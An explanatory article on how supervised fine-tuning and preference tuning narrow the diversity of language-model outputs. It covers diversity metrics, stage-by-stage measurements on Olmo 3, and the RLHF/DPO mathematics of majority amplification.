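# Preference Tuning and the Diversity and Range of Language-Model Outputs

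## How a language model gets its range, and how it is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During pretraining, it learns to predict a very large collection of text and becomes a *base model*. During post-training, developers teach the base model to behave as an assistant. Part of post-training is *preference tuning*, which raises the probability of answers that judges liked and lowers the probability of answers they rejected. Tuned models are more useful than base models and usually more accurate, but when asked the same open question many times, they tend to give answers that are more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines this pattern across fifteen tasks. The loss of diversity matters to a novelist who wants a character's dialect on the page, or to a social scientist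 who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents.

### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

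P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, to make the training corpus as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, the sum of −log P(token | preceding tokens) over every token in the corpus.

A model's range comes from this loss. Suppose a phrase occurs a thousand times in the corpus, and the next word is "you" 700 times, "y'all" 250 times and "yinz" (a Pittsburgh form) 50 times. The loss is lowest when the model assigns these words probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A model that gave "yinz" a probability of zero would incur an infinite loss the first time the word appeared. So pretraining pushes a model to predict rare forms about as often as people wrote them. The fit is never perfect, and the model has few examples from which to learn the rare forms.

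A program turns probabilities into text by drawing a token at random according to them, appending it and repeating. Before each draw, most systems adjust the probabilities with a setting called *temperature*, written t. The program raises each probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results to sum to 1. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains, t = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, values above 1 flatten it and values below 1 sharpen it. At t = 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) calls greedy sampling.

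In the example, t = 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, so "yinz" falls from one draw in 20 to about one in 220. Many systems also apply top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at t = 0.6 with a threshold of 0.95. With those settings "yinz" would never appear, because the two more common words already cover 99 per cent of the probability. Any measure of diversity therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so models need to be compared at the same settings.

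Raising the temperature increases variety by making every unlikely token more probable, including senseless ones. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that lower temperatures gave better text but less variety. *LLM Discussion* (2024) tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on a creativity test. Variety rose with temperature, but creativity scores did not, and from 1.6 upward the model returned unrecognisable symbols. Newer models may tolerate higher temperatures. Even so, changing the temperature never changes which token is most likely, and raising it does not favour an unusual voice over an error.

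### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data and intermediate models for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. They then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering ("midtraining"), and on another 50 or 100 billion to teach them to handle long documents. The midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning. A modern base model has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, so its output does not purely reflect how people write.

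A base model still behaves like a text-completer. Lambert gave one, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the name George W. Bush, then kept going with text about senators and executive orders and fragments of web metadata. A post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, answered in two sentences and stopped.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** produces most of that change in form. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is usually computed only on the answer. What the model learns depends on who wrote the answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard, people wrote most of them, and about 10,000 examples were enough. Now other models write most of the answers. Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million examples for the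 "Think" version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers, and all of them come from two teacher models. The "Instruct" version, which answers directly, learned from a wider set of sources.

**Preference tuning** works on whole answers and needs pairs of them, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. Its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide into three steps. People compare the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but is simpler. Türkoğlu (2026),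 in *Large Language Models*, explains that DPO trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model and without generating new answers during training.

Preference data rarely records the taste of a large public. Türkoğlu notes that InstructGPT relied on about 40 labellers, most of them English speakers. Many of the pairs in Olmo 3's preference data had no human judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, so these pairs reflect only the difference between a strong model and a weak one. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models, so these pairs reflect GPT-4.1's taste.

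**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** uses prompts whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model answers, the program checks the answer, and training makes correct answers more likely. Olmo 3's training used about 105,000 prompts at this stage. A pure correctness check doesn't score voice or style, so any effect on them is a side effect.

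Developers do not all follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5, an open model that went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. Olmo 3 also has an "RL-Zero" line that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that developers who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning, although they typically start from a model that has already had some of it. Lambert describes a newer pattern in which a laboratory trains several specialist models and then uses them all to teach one final model; Kimi K3 had nine specialists. Most leading companies publish few details, so evidence about what each stage does comes mainly from small open models such as Olmo 3.

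Post-training used to take little computation compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT and RLHF together used less than 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining, by Türkoğlu's figures. This encouraged the view, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory, that post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. If so, a tuned model's parameters could still contain a voice that the model no longer uses. Lambert thinks the theory fits lighter post-training recipes better than the newest ones, in which reinforcement learning takes a large and growing share of the computation.

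### Diversity and range

*Diversity* is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt many times. *Range* is the set of voices, views and styles it can produce when asked. If a model answers "How do I get to the station?" a hundred times, always in standard English, its answers to that prompt have no diversity of dialect. Glaswegian is still within its range if it can write the dialect convincingly on request. *Steerability*, a related property, is how faithfully the model takes on the voice a prompt describes, rather than caricaturing it.

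A model can also produce diverse answers while having a limited range. It might give a hundred very different answers to a political question and never state the view of some small group, even on request. Karouzos and colleagues make a similar distinction between "distributional" diversity, meaning statistical spread, and "representational" diversity, meaning the presence of different perspectives. They say their measurements capture only the spread and cannot identify which perspectives have been lost. The same limit applies to most of the research on narrowing. An experimenter can measure diversity by repeating a prompt. Range is much harder to measure, because the experimenter has to change the prompt and know what a good answer in the requested voice looks like.

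### Measures of diversity

The simplest measures count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines n-gram diversity as the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so some researchers use a version that corrects for length. Self-BLEU measures how much the word sequences in different answers overlap, so a lower score means more variety.

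Other measures are meant to compare meanings. A neural network called an encoder converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between them, serves as a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. Averaging this distance over all pairs of answers gives a single score.

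Friedman and Dieng's *Vendi score* starts from the same pairwise similarities but converts them into a count. For n answers, let K be the n × n table of similarities, with 1 for identical answers, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The result ranges from 1, when all the answers are the same, to n, when all are completely different, and can be read as the effective number of distinct answers. When the answers form groups that are identical within each group and completely different across groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers.

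The measures can give very different results for the same set of answers. For example, a model asked ten times for one tip for a new gardener might give the same advice in ten wordings ("Go easy with the hose", "Most beginners drown their plants", "Let the soil dry out first"), without repeating any two-word sequence. Or it might fill in a template with ten different plants ("You should grow beans", "You should grow mint"). For simplicity, this example treats two answers as fully alike if they give the same advice and fully unlike otherwise.

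| Ten answers | Two-word sequences: different ÷ total | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tip, ten wordings | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine of one tip, one of another, all worded differently | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Five each of two tips, all worded differently | 1.00 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Two each of five tips, all worded differently | 1.00 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Ten tips, one template | 0.40 | 1.00 | 10 |

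The top row is as varied as a set can be when measured by word sequences, and the bottom row is the least varied. The order reverses when variety is measured by meaning. The two meaning-based columns also differ from each other, since the Vendi score doubles between five tips and ten while the average distance barely changes. Friedman and Dieng criticize averages for leveling off in this way.

Real models show the same split. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Diversity would have appeared to increase if they had measured only the wording.

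Meaning-based measures also have problems. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 of them on sets of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. No measure responded to just one of these properties. Average pairwise distance, the most popular choice, did worse on Wikipedia sentences than several other measures, including the Vendi score, and its results changed with the encoder. Studies of language models typically compare only a dozen or so answers per prompt, so the rankings may not carry over exactly.

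The choice of encoder matters most when measuring voice. Su and colleagues found that an encoder sensitive to style could not detect differences in meaning. An encoder built to match meanings very probably has the opposite weakness, and would place a sentence and its translation into dialect close together. If so, a model could lose all its dialects with little change in the usual semantic scores.

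Karouzos and colleagues also use a classifier to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Their score is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they conflict.

When the possible answers form a fixed list, as in a survey, one can compare their probabilities directly. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three options and a model's answers split 90, 10 and 0, the differences are 40, 20 and 20 points. The distance is therefore 0.40, meaning that 40 per cent of the model's answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

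*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which preference tuning uses for its penalty, adds up P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over the options, so its value depends on which distribution is P and which is Q. With the people's answers as P and the model's as Q, it is infinite here, because the model never gives an answer that a fifth of the people gave. With the two swapped, it is only about 0.42.

### When less diversity is an improvement

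A low score on any of these measures is not bad in itself, because wrong answers also add variety. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model got between eight and nine of every sixteen attempts right, while the finished models got about fifteen right, so much of the variety they lost came from wrong answers.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. Less than 10 per cent of the drop remained on one set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test that checks only whether an answer follows instructions about its form. Most of the loss on that test was therefore a narrowing among acceptable answers.

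The method works only when answers can be marked right or wrong, which stories cannot. On the story prompts, the effective number of distinct stories in sixteen attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The change is better for someone who wants one good story than for someone who wants sixteen different ones, and the evidence that quality improved depends on the judgments of another tuned model.

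## Where diversity is lost during post-training

Users noticed that tuned models repeat themselves before researchers had measured it carefully, and at first they blamed the wrong training method. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, described the behaviour in text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model. Asked "are bugs real?" repeatedly at temperature 1, the model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99 per cent. The untuned model davinci gave a wide range of replies. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

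Janus found that the two models ranked the numbers in unrelated orders, except that both gave 42 a high probability. A low temperature would have left the order unchanged, so it can't fully explain the difference. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the tuned model's replies about bugs, and raising it to 1.9 made them incoherent. When Janus rewrote some replies partway through, the model usually went along with the change for about a sentence, then returned to its stock ending that each individual must decide whether bugs are real.

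Janus and many others wrongly attributed all this to RLHF. As Janus reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used a form of supervised fine-tuning. The model learned from answers written by people and from model answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. According to OpenAI's Jan Leike, few if any of those model answers came from base models.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The strong bias toward 97 was gone, and across four prompts asking for random numbers, no type of training consistently gave the narrowest spread. The writer Gwern objected that the test measured only uncertainty about the next token. A model can have many ways to word each line and still write the same kind of poem every time, and Gwern found text-davinci-003 much worse in this respect than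 its predecessor. Janus had relayed a similar account from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, that researchers there once trained a model too hard against a reward model that scored positive sentiment, and that afterward its stories ended in wedding parties whatever the prompt.

### Early comparisons of training stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the stages more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF with about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much the summaries varied in wording, differed in meaning and contradicted each other. The RLHF model's summaries of any one post were much more alike than the SFT model's, and on some measures its summaries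 of different posts were more alike too. However, the RLHF model did better than the SFT model on material unlike its training data, such as news articles.

This comparison starts from the SFT model, so it shows only what RLHF removed, not what SFT had already removed. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. For example, a presentation of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites Kirk and colleagues for the statement that the loss "does not occur for SFT models".

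The result also depended on the task. In a second comparison, on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. One possible reason is that the SFT model in this comparison was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003. If those answers already varied little, RLHF had less diversity to remove.

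In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models under controlled conditions and took measurements at each stage. They separated the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, which Gwern had accused others of confusing. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

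By 2025 researchers agreed that base models produce more varied outputs than post-trained models (for example, West and Potts, *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*, 2025), but they disagreed about which stage of post-training reduces variety most. Karouzos and colleagues review studies that put the main loss at the reward step for creative tasks, at DPO for stories and at SFT for reasoning. These studies used different models and data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

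### Three routes from one base model

The Olmo 3 family allowed a better comparison because its developers post-trained one base model in three ways and released the intermediate versions. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models trained without SFT or DPO. The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, general instructions, stories and conversations about contested values. For most tasks, they used 500 prompts, with 16 answers to each. They removed the Think models' reasoning before taking measurements, so their results describe only the final answers.

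The table shows how much the average distance in meaning between answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's distance. The "open-ended" rows average four of the tasks: stories, general instructions, contested values and difficult requests from real users.

| Route and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
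| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |
| Think, open-ended | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39 |
| Instruct, open-ended | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33 |

The Think and Instruct models ended up with almost equally low diversity. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, while 16 from either finished model were equivalent to about 1.8.

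Across all 15 tasks, the Think line lost nearly all of its diversity at SFT, while the Instruct line lost a good part of its diversity at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Think was trained on a narrow set of answers from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which left little diversity for DPO to remove. Instruct's data came from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so it had more diversity left when DPO began.

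The contrast is much weaker in the open-ended rows. Instruct's large losses at DPO came mostly from summaries, mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and predicting program output. On the contested-values prompts, SFT removed 65 per cent of the base model's diversity and DPO another 11. On the stories, SFT removed 49 per cent and DPO another 9. SFT caused most of the loss of diversity on both routes for the kinds of writing in which voice and viewpoint matter most.

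The explanation by data is hard to test on the Instruct line because its developers started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity by then. The Instruct data restored roughly 40 per cent of what was missing, leaving the net loss of 38 per cent shown in the table. This recovery suggests that broader data helps, but how much diversity the Instruct data would have removed from a fresh base model is unknown. The two datasets also differ in more than their number of sources, since the Instruct data leaves out reasoning and adds examples of calling software tools.

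*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) ran a cleaner test by changing only the variety of the SFT examples. Two Qwen3 models were trained on either diverse or similar worked solutions, then went through the same reinforcement learning. The models trained on diverse solutions generalised better. This suggests that the composition of SFT data has lasting effects, though the benefit was in problem solving, not variety of voice.

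All 13 models in the comparison have 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model, and much larger models could behave differently. That base model had also seen instructions and worked answers during midtraining, so its outputs may already have been less diverse than those of a model trained only on ordinary text. If so, the true losses are larger than those in the table.

### What reinforcement learning did

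The last stage of training for Think and Instruct rewarded verifiably correct answers, with no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. This stage slightly increased Think's diversity and slightly reduced Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's diversity was already as low as it could go, so it could only rise. These changes are averages, and the effect on some tasks was large. On school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37 per cent of the base model's during this stage, as training concentrated probability on one standard way to solve each problem.

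Most of the RL-Zero models had hardly changed from the base model, so RL-Zero's 93 per cent does not prove that reinforcement learning is harmless. These models solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the school problems on the first try, against 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's about half the time, as it would if the stories had not improved. One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, did improve: its success rate on a set of programming problems rose from under 2 per cent to 66 per cent. Its programs still varied as much overall as the base model's, so a large gain in ability does not always bring a collapse in diversity.

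The reward had some effect on diversity. A model rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, and one rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88 per cent.

### Varied wording, similar content

As on the stories, both finished models' answers on many tasks became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. On the contested-values prompts, the length-corrected score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think and 0.70 in Instruct, while the distance in meaning between answers fell by 78 per cent in both.

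Some of the rise may occur because base models tend to get stuck in loops, and the score also drops when a single answer repeats itself. Wording became less varied on some tasks, including the school mathematics and algebra problems and one of the two sets of news summaries.

On the contested-values prompts, the contradiction score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Scores above 1 indicate conflict, so Think may have kept some real disagreement that Instruct lost. Think may also just have been inconsistent, and Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

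### Switching the reasoning off

The Think models' reasoning might make their answers alike by leading every attempt through the same steps to the same conclusion. If so, users could get the variety back by turning the reasoning off. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, so that the model went straight to its answer.

This did little to increase diversity on 12 of the 15 tasks. The average distance in meaning rose from 0.091 to 0.102 on the contested-values prompts, compared with 0.408 for the base model, and from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories, compared with 0.540. On one set of programming problems, the distance fell by half. Accuracy also dropped on some tasks, by 18 percentage points on the school mathematics problems and by about 30 on harder geometry.

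Karouzos and colleagues conclude that removing the reasoning recovered no diversity on any task, but their own detailed results show three exceptions, all of them summarisation tasks:

| Summaries of | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning | Judge prefers Think's summary to the reference | The same, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
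| News (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News (BBC) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

Diversity roughly doubled, and on the Reddit posts it almost returned to the base model's level. But quality collapsed at the same time, so many of the new summaries were probably different because they were bad. The broader conclusion still holds for the other tasks: SFT's changes to the model's parameters narrow its answers whether or not it reasons first, and a user cannot undo this with a setting.

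### Separating lost errors from lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these out, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured distances on six tasks among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, the average distance among all answers fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model, while the average among correct programs fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. The drop among correct programs was 0.032, about a tenth of the total drop of 0.318, and the rest came from wrong programs disappearing.

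On other tasks, narrowing among correct answers accounted for more of the loss, at 38 per cent on a second set of programming problems and around 60 per cent in mathematics. These figures are rough because measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two to the same prompt. The base model solved few of the programming problems, so its score for correct programs comes from a small and probably easy selection.

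Reduced diversity is a practical drawback even on questions with right or wrong answers. A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. On school mathematics problems, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent. It raised Think's accuracy from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent, partly because Think already made few errors and partly because its 16 solutions to each problem were nearly identical and so added little independent evidence.

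Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) viewed preference tuning more favourably in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise it, preference-tuned models keep higher diversity among high-quality outputs. This seems to contradict the Olmo 3 results, where the base model's correct answers were usually further apart than the tuned models'. The two findings can both hold if one counts good answers and the other measures the distance between them. Given 16 attempts, the Olmo 3 base model wrote at least one working program for 14 per cent of the problems in the example above, and the finished Instruct model did so for 98 per cent. Someone who needs usable alternatives may therefore get more from the tuned model.

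This method does not work for stories or for opinions on contested questions, where unusual answers are most likely to be worth keeping.

### Tuned models that vary too much

All of these studies treat the base model as the standard. Skobelev and colleagues instead compared tuned models with people and found that some of the models vary too much.

Their measure is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. For a list of options with probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

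C(p) = p₁² + p₂² + …

If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three options, C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If a model splits 90, 10 and 0 per cent, its C is 0.82. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the people's, which here is about 2.2. An R above 1 means the model is too concentrated. A model that chose evenly among the three options would have R = 0.88 and be too spread out. For longer answers, a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the test for identical answers.

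Skobelev and colleagues then asked what imperfect training does to this ratio. Suppose one trains a model many times on different samples of the same size. Let b be its average error, meaning its average probabilities minus the true ones. Then the average ratio is

1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between training runs. Neither the variance nor the squared error ‖b‖² can be negative, so they can only add to collapse. The term p·b can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to people's most common answers, and it can then outweigh the other two terms. Training on a limited sample can therefore leave a model too narrow or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained small models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew.

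They also proved that the gap closes as a model learns its target better:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here q is the model's distribution. SFT lowers this same divergence between the source of its examples and the model. If SFT brings the divergence close to zero, the model must be about as concentrated as its examples.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this on real data by further training four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large social surveys. They used a form of SFT that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Before this training, three of the four models had typical collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human answers, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, some below the human level and some above it, and moved towards that level with training.

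SFT pulls a model towards the variety of its training examples, so it does not always narrow the model. Examples from thousands of survey respondents make a model's answers more varied, and examples from two teacher models probably make them less varied, which fits what happened to Think. The ratio has a serious limitation because it compares only how concentrated the answers are. If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent across three answers and a model split 20, 30 and 50, the model would score a perfect 1 even though it had swapped the most and least common answers.

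There is other evidence that SFT can add variety. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared three successive versions of a mathematics model and found that SFT made its token choices more diverse, while reinforcement learning made them less so. The SFT version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned from DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers. The two results may be compatible, since Karouzos and colleagues measured only the final answers, and a model could reason in more varied ways yet give more uniform final answers.

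### How much each stage contributes

A second measurement, on Olmo 3's predecessor OLMo 2, helps check the shares. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) fed ten answers to the same prompt, in sequence, into a separate base model. If the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. Their score multiplies how unpredictable the last answer remains by a measure of how plausible the answers are, so that random noise does not count as diversity.

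On general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 for the OLMo 2 base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. SFT therefore accounts for about 76 per cent of the loss, DPO for 22 per cent and reinforcement learning for 2 per cent. On prompts selected because they allow many good answers, the shares were 63, 32 and 5 per cent. Part of the drop at SFT could come from prompt format, because Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain text and the tuned models their usual chat layout.

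Supervised fine-tuning was the largest source of the diversity loss in both generations of these models. It accounted for nearly all of the loss in Think. In Instruct, it accounted for nearly 60 per cent across all tasks and more than 80 per cent on the open-ended ones. Preference tuning accounted for between a few per cent and about a third.

These shares understate how much diversity preference tuning can remove, because it can only act on the diversity that SFT leaves. In Instruct, DPO removed more than a third of the diversity that remained after SFT. Kirk and colleagues found a large effect on summaries, where the SFT model's outputs were still varied. A model whose SFT data was broad and human-written would probably lose a larger share during preference tuning than Olmo 3 did.

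Preference tuning may also have contributed to a loss of diversity that appears at SFT. Some of Instruct's training answers came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF, and text-davinci-002 had learned largely from the answers of earlier tuned models. If preference tuning narrowed the range of those earlier models, the models trained on their answers learned the narrower range by imitation, and the loss shows up under SFT when diversity is measured stage by stage.

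## Why preference optimisation favours the most common answer

When a modest majority of judges prefer one answer, preference tuning can make a model give that answer almost every time, even if every part of the training works as intended. This follows from the quantity that RLHF maximises. Judges may also prefer familiar text to equally good but less familiar text, and RLHF magnifies that preference in the same way.

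### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the starting model, which is usually the model after SFT. Let π(y) be its probability under the tuned model, and r(y) its reward. RLHF searches for the π that maximises

(average reward of answers drawn from π) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty. Without it, the best π would give all the probability to the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51 per cent of judges and the other by 49 per cent. An accurate reward model would score the first answer slightly higher, and a model tuned without the penalty would never give the second.

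With the penalty, the solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer starts from its old probability, and tuning multiplies that by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. To check that this is the maximum, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

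Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

The exponential makes the odds between answers very sensitive to β. If answer A has a reward 0.5 higher than answer B, tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.65 at β = 1 and by about 150 at β = 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

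### From a majority to near-certainty

The judges' choices set that scale. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts rewards into the chance of winning a comparison:

P(a judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If a share p of judges prefers A, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1−p)). Putting this difference into the solution gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

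Slocum and colleagues derived an equivalent formula and noted that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Tuning therefore raises the judges' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80 per cent of judges prefer A, their odds are 4 to 1, and tuning at β = 0.1 raises them to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A model that initially gave both answers equally often would then give A about 99.9999 per cent of the time.

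The table shows how often the optimal model gives A after an even start.

| Judges who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the split in the judges' preferences. At lower values of β, it amplifies even small preferences, such as a slight one for one of two synonyms. The starting odds stay the same only if the judges are exactly tied.

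The same thing happens with longer lists of answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20, 15 and 10 per cent. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and β = 0.1, the optimal model would choose the minimum wage 99.996 per cent of the time.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. The same is true of π*, since the exponential factor is never zero. But in the 80 per cent example, a user would need about a million attempts to see the minority's answer.

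DPO gives the same result in the two-answer case. It uses β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of y and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the judges' choices. The fit is best when the log-odds of A against B have moved by log(p/(1−p))/β, as in the formula above. However, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under a certain condition, and that DPO converges to a different model when the condition fails.

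The formula also preserves the starting model's leanings. If judges split evenly between tea and coffee but the starting model suggests coffee 90 per cent of the time, the optimal model still suggests coffee 90 per cent of the time, whatever the value of β. Xiao and colleagues call this mismatch with people's preferences an algorithmic bias. In its extreme form, which they call *preference collapse*, minority preferences almost disappear. They show that the bias remains even with a perfect reward model, whereas earlier work had often blamed reward models that fit human preferences badly. The bias could mislead, for example, a restaurant chain that asked a model whether customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat one.

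Amplifying the majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree about 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Where disagreement is random error, the tuned model acts like a majority vote and filters out mistakes. On matters of taste or politics, disagreement is information about people, and the tuned model loses it. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the two cases because it records only the share of raters who chose each answer.

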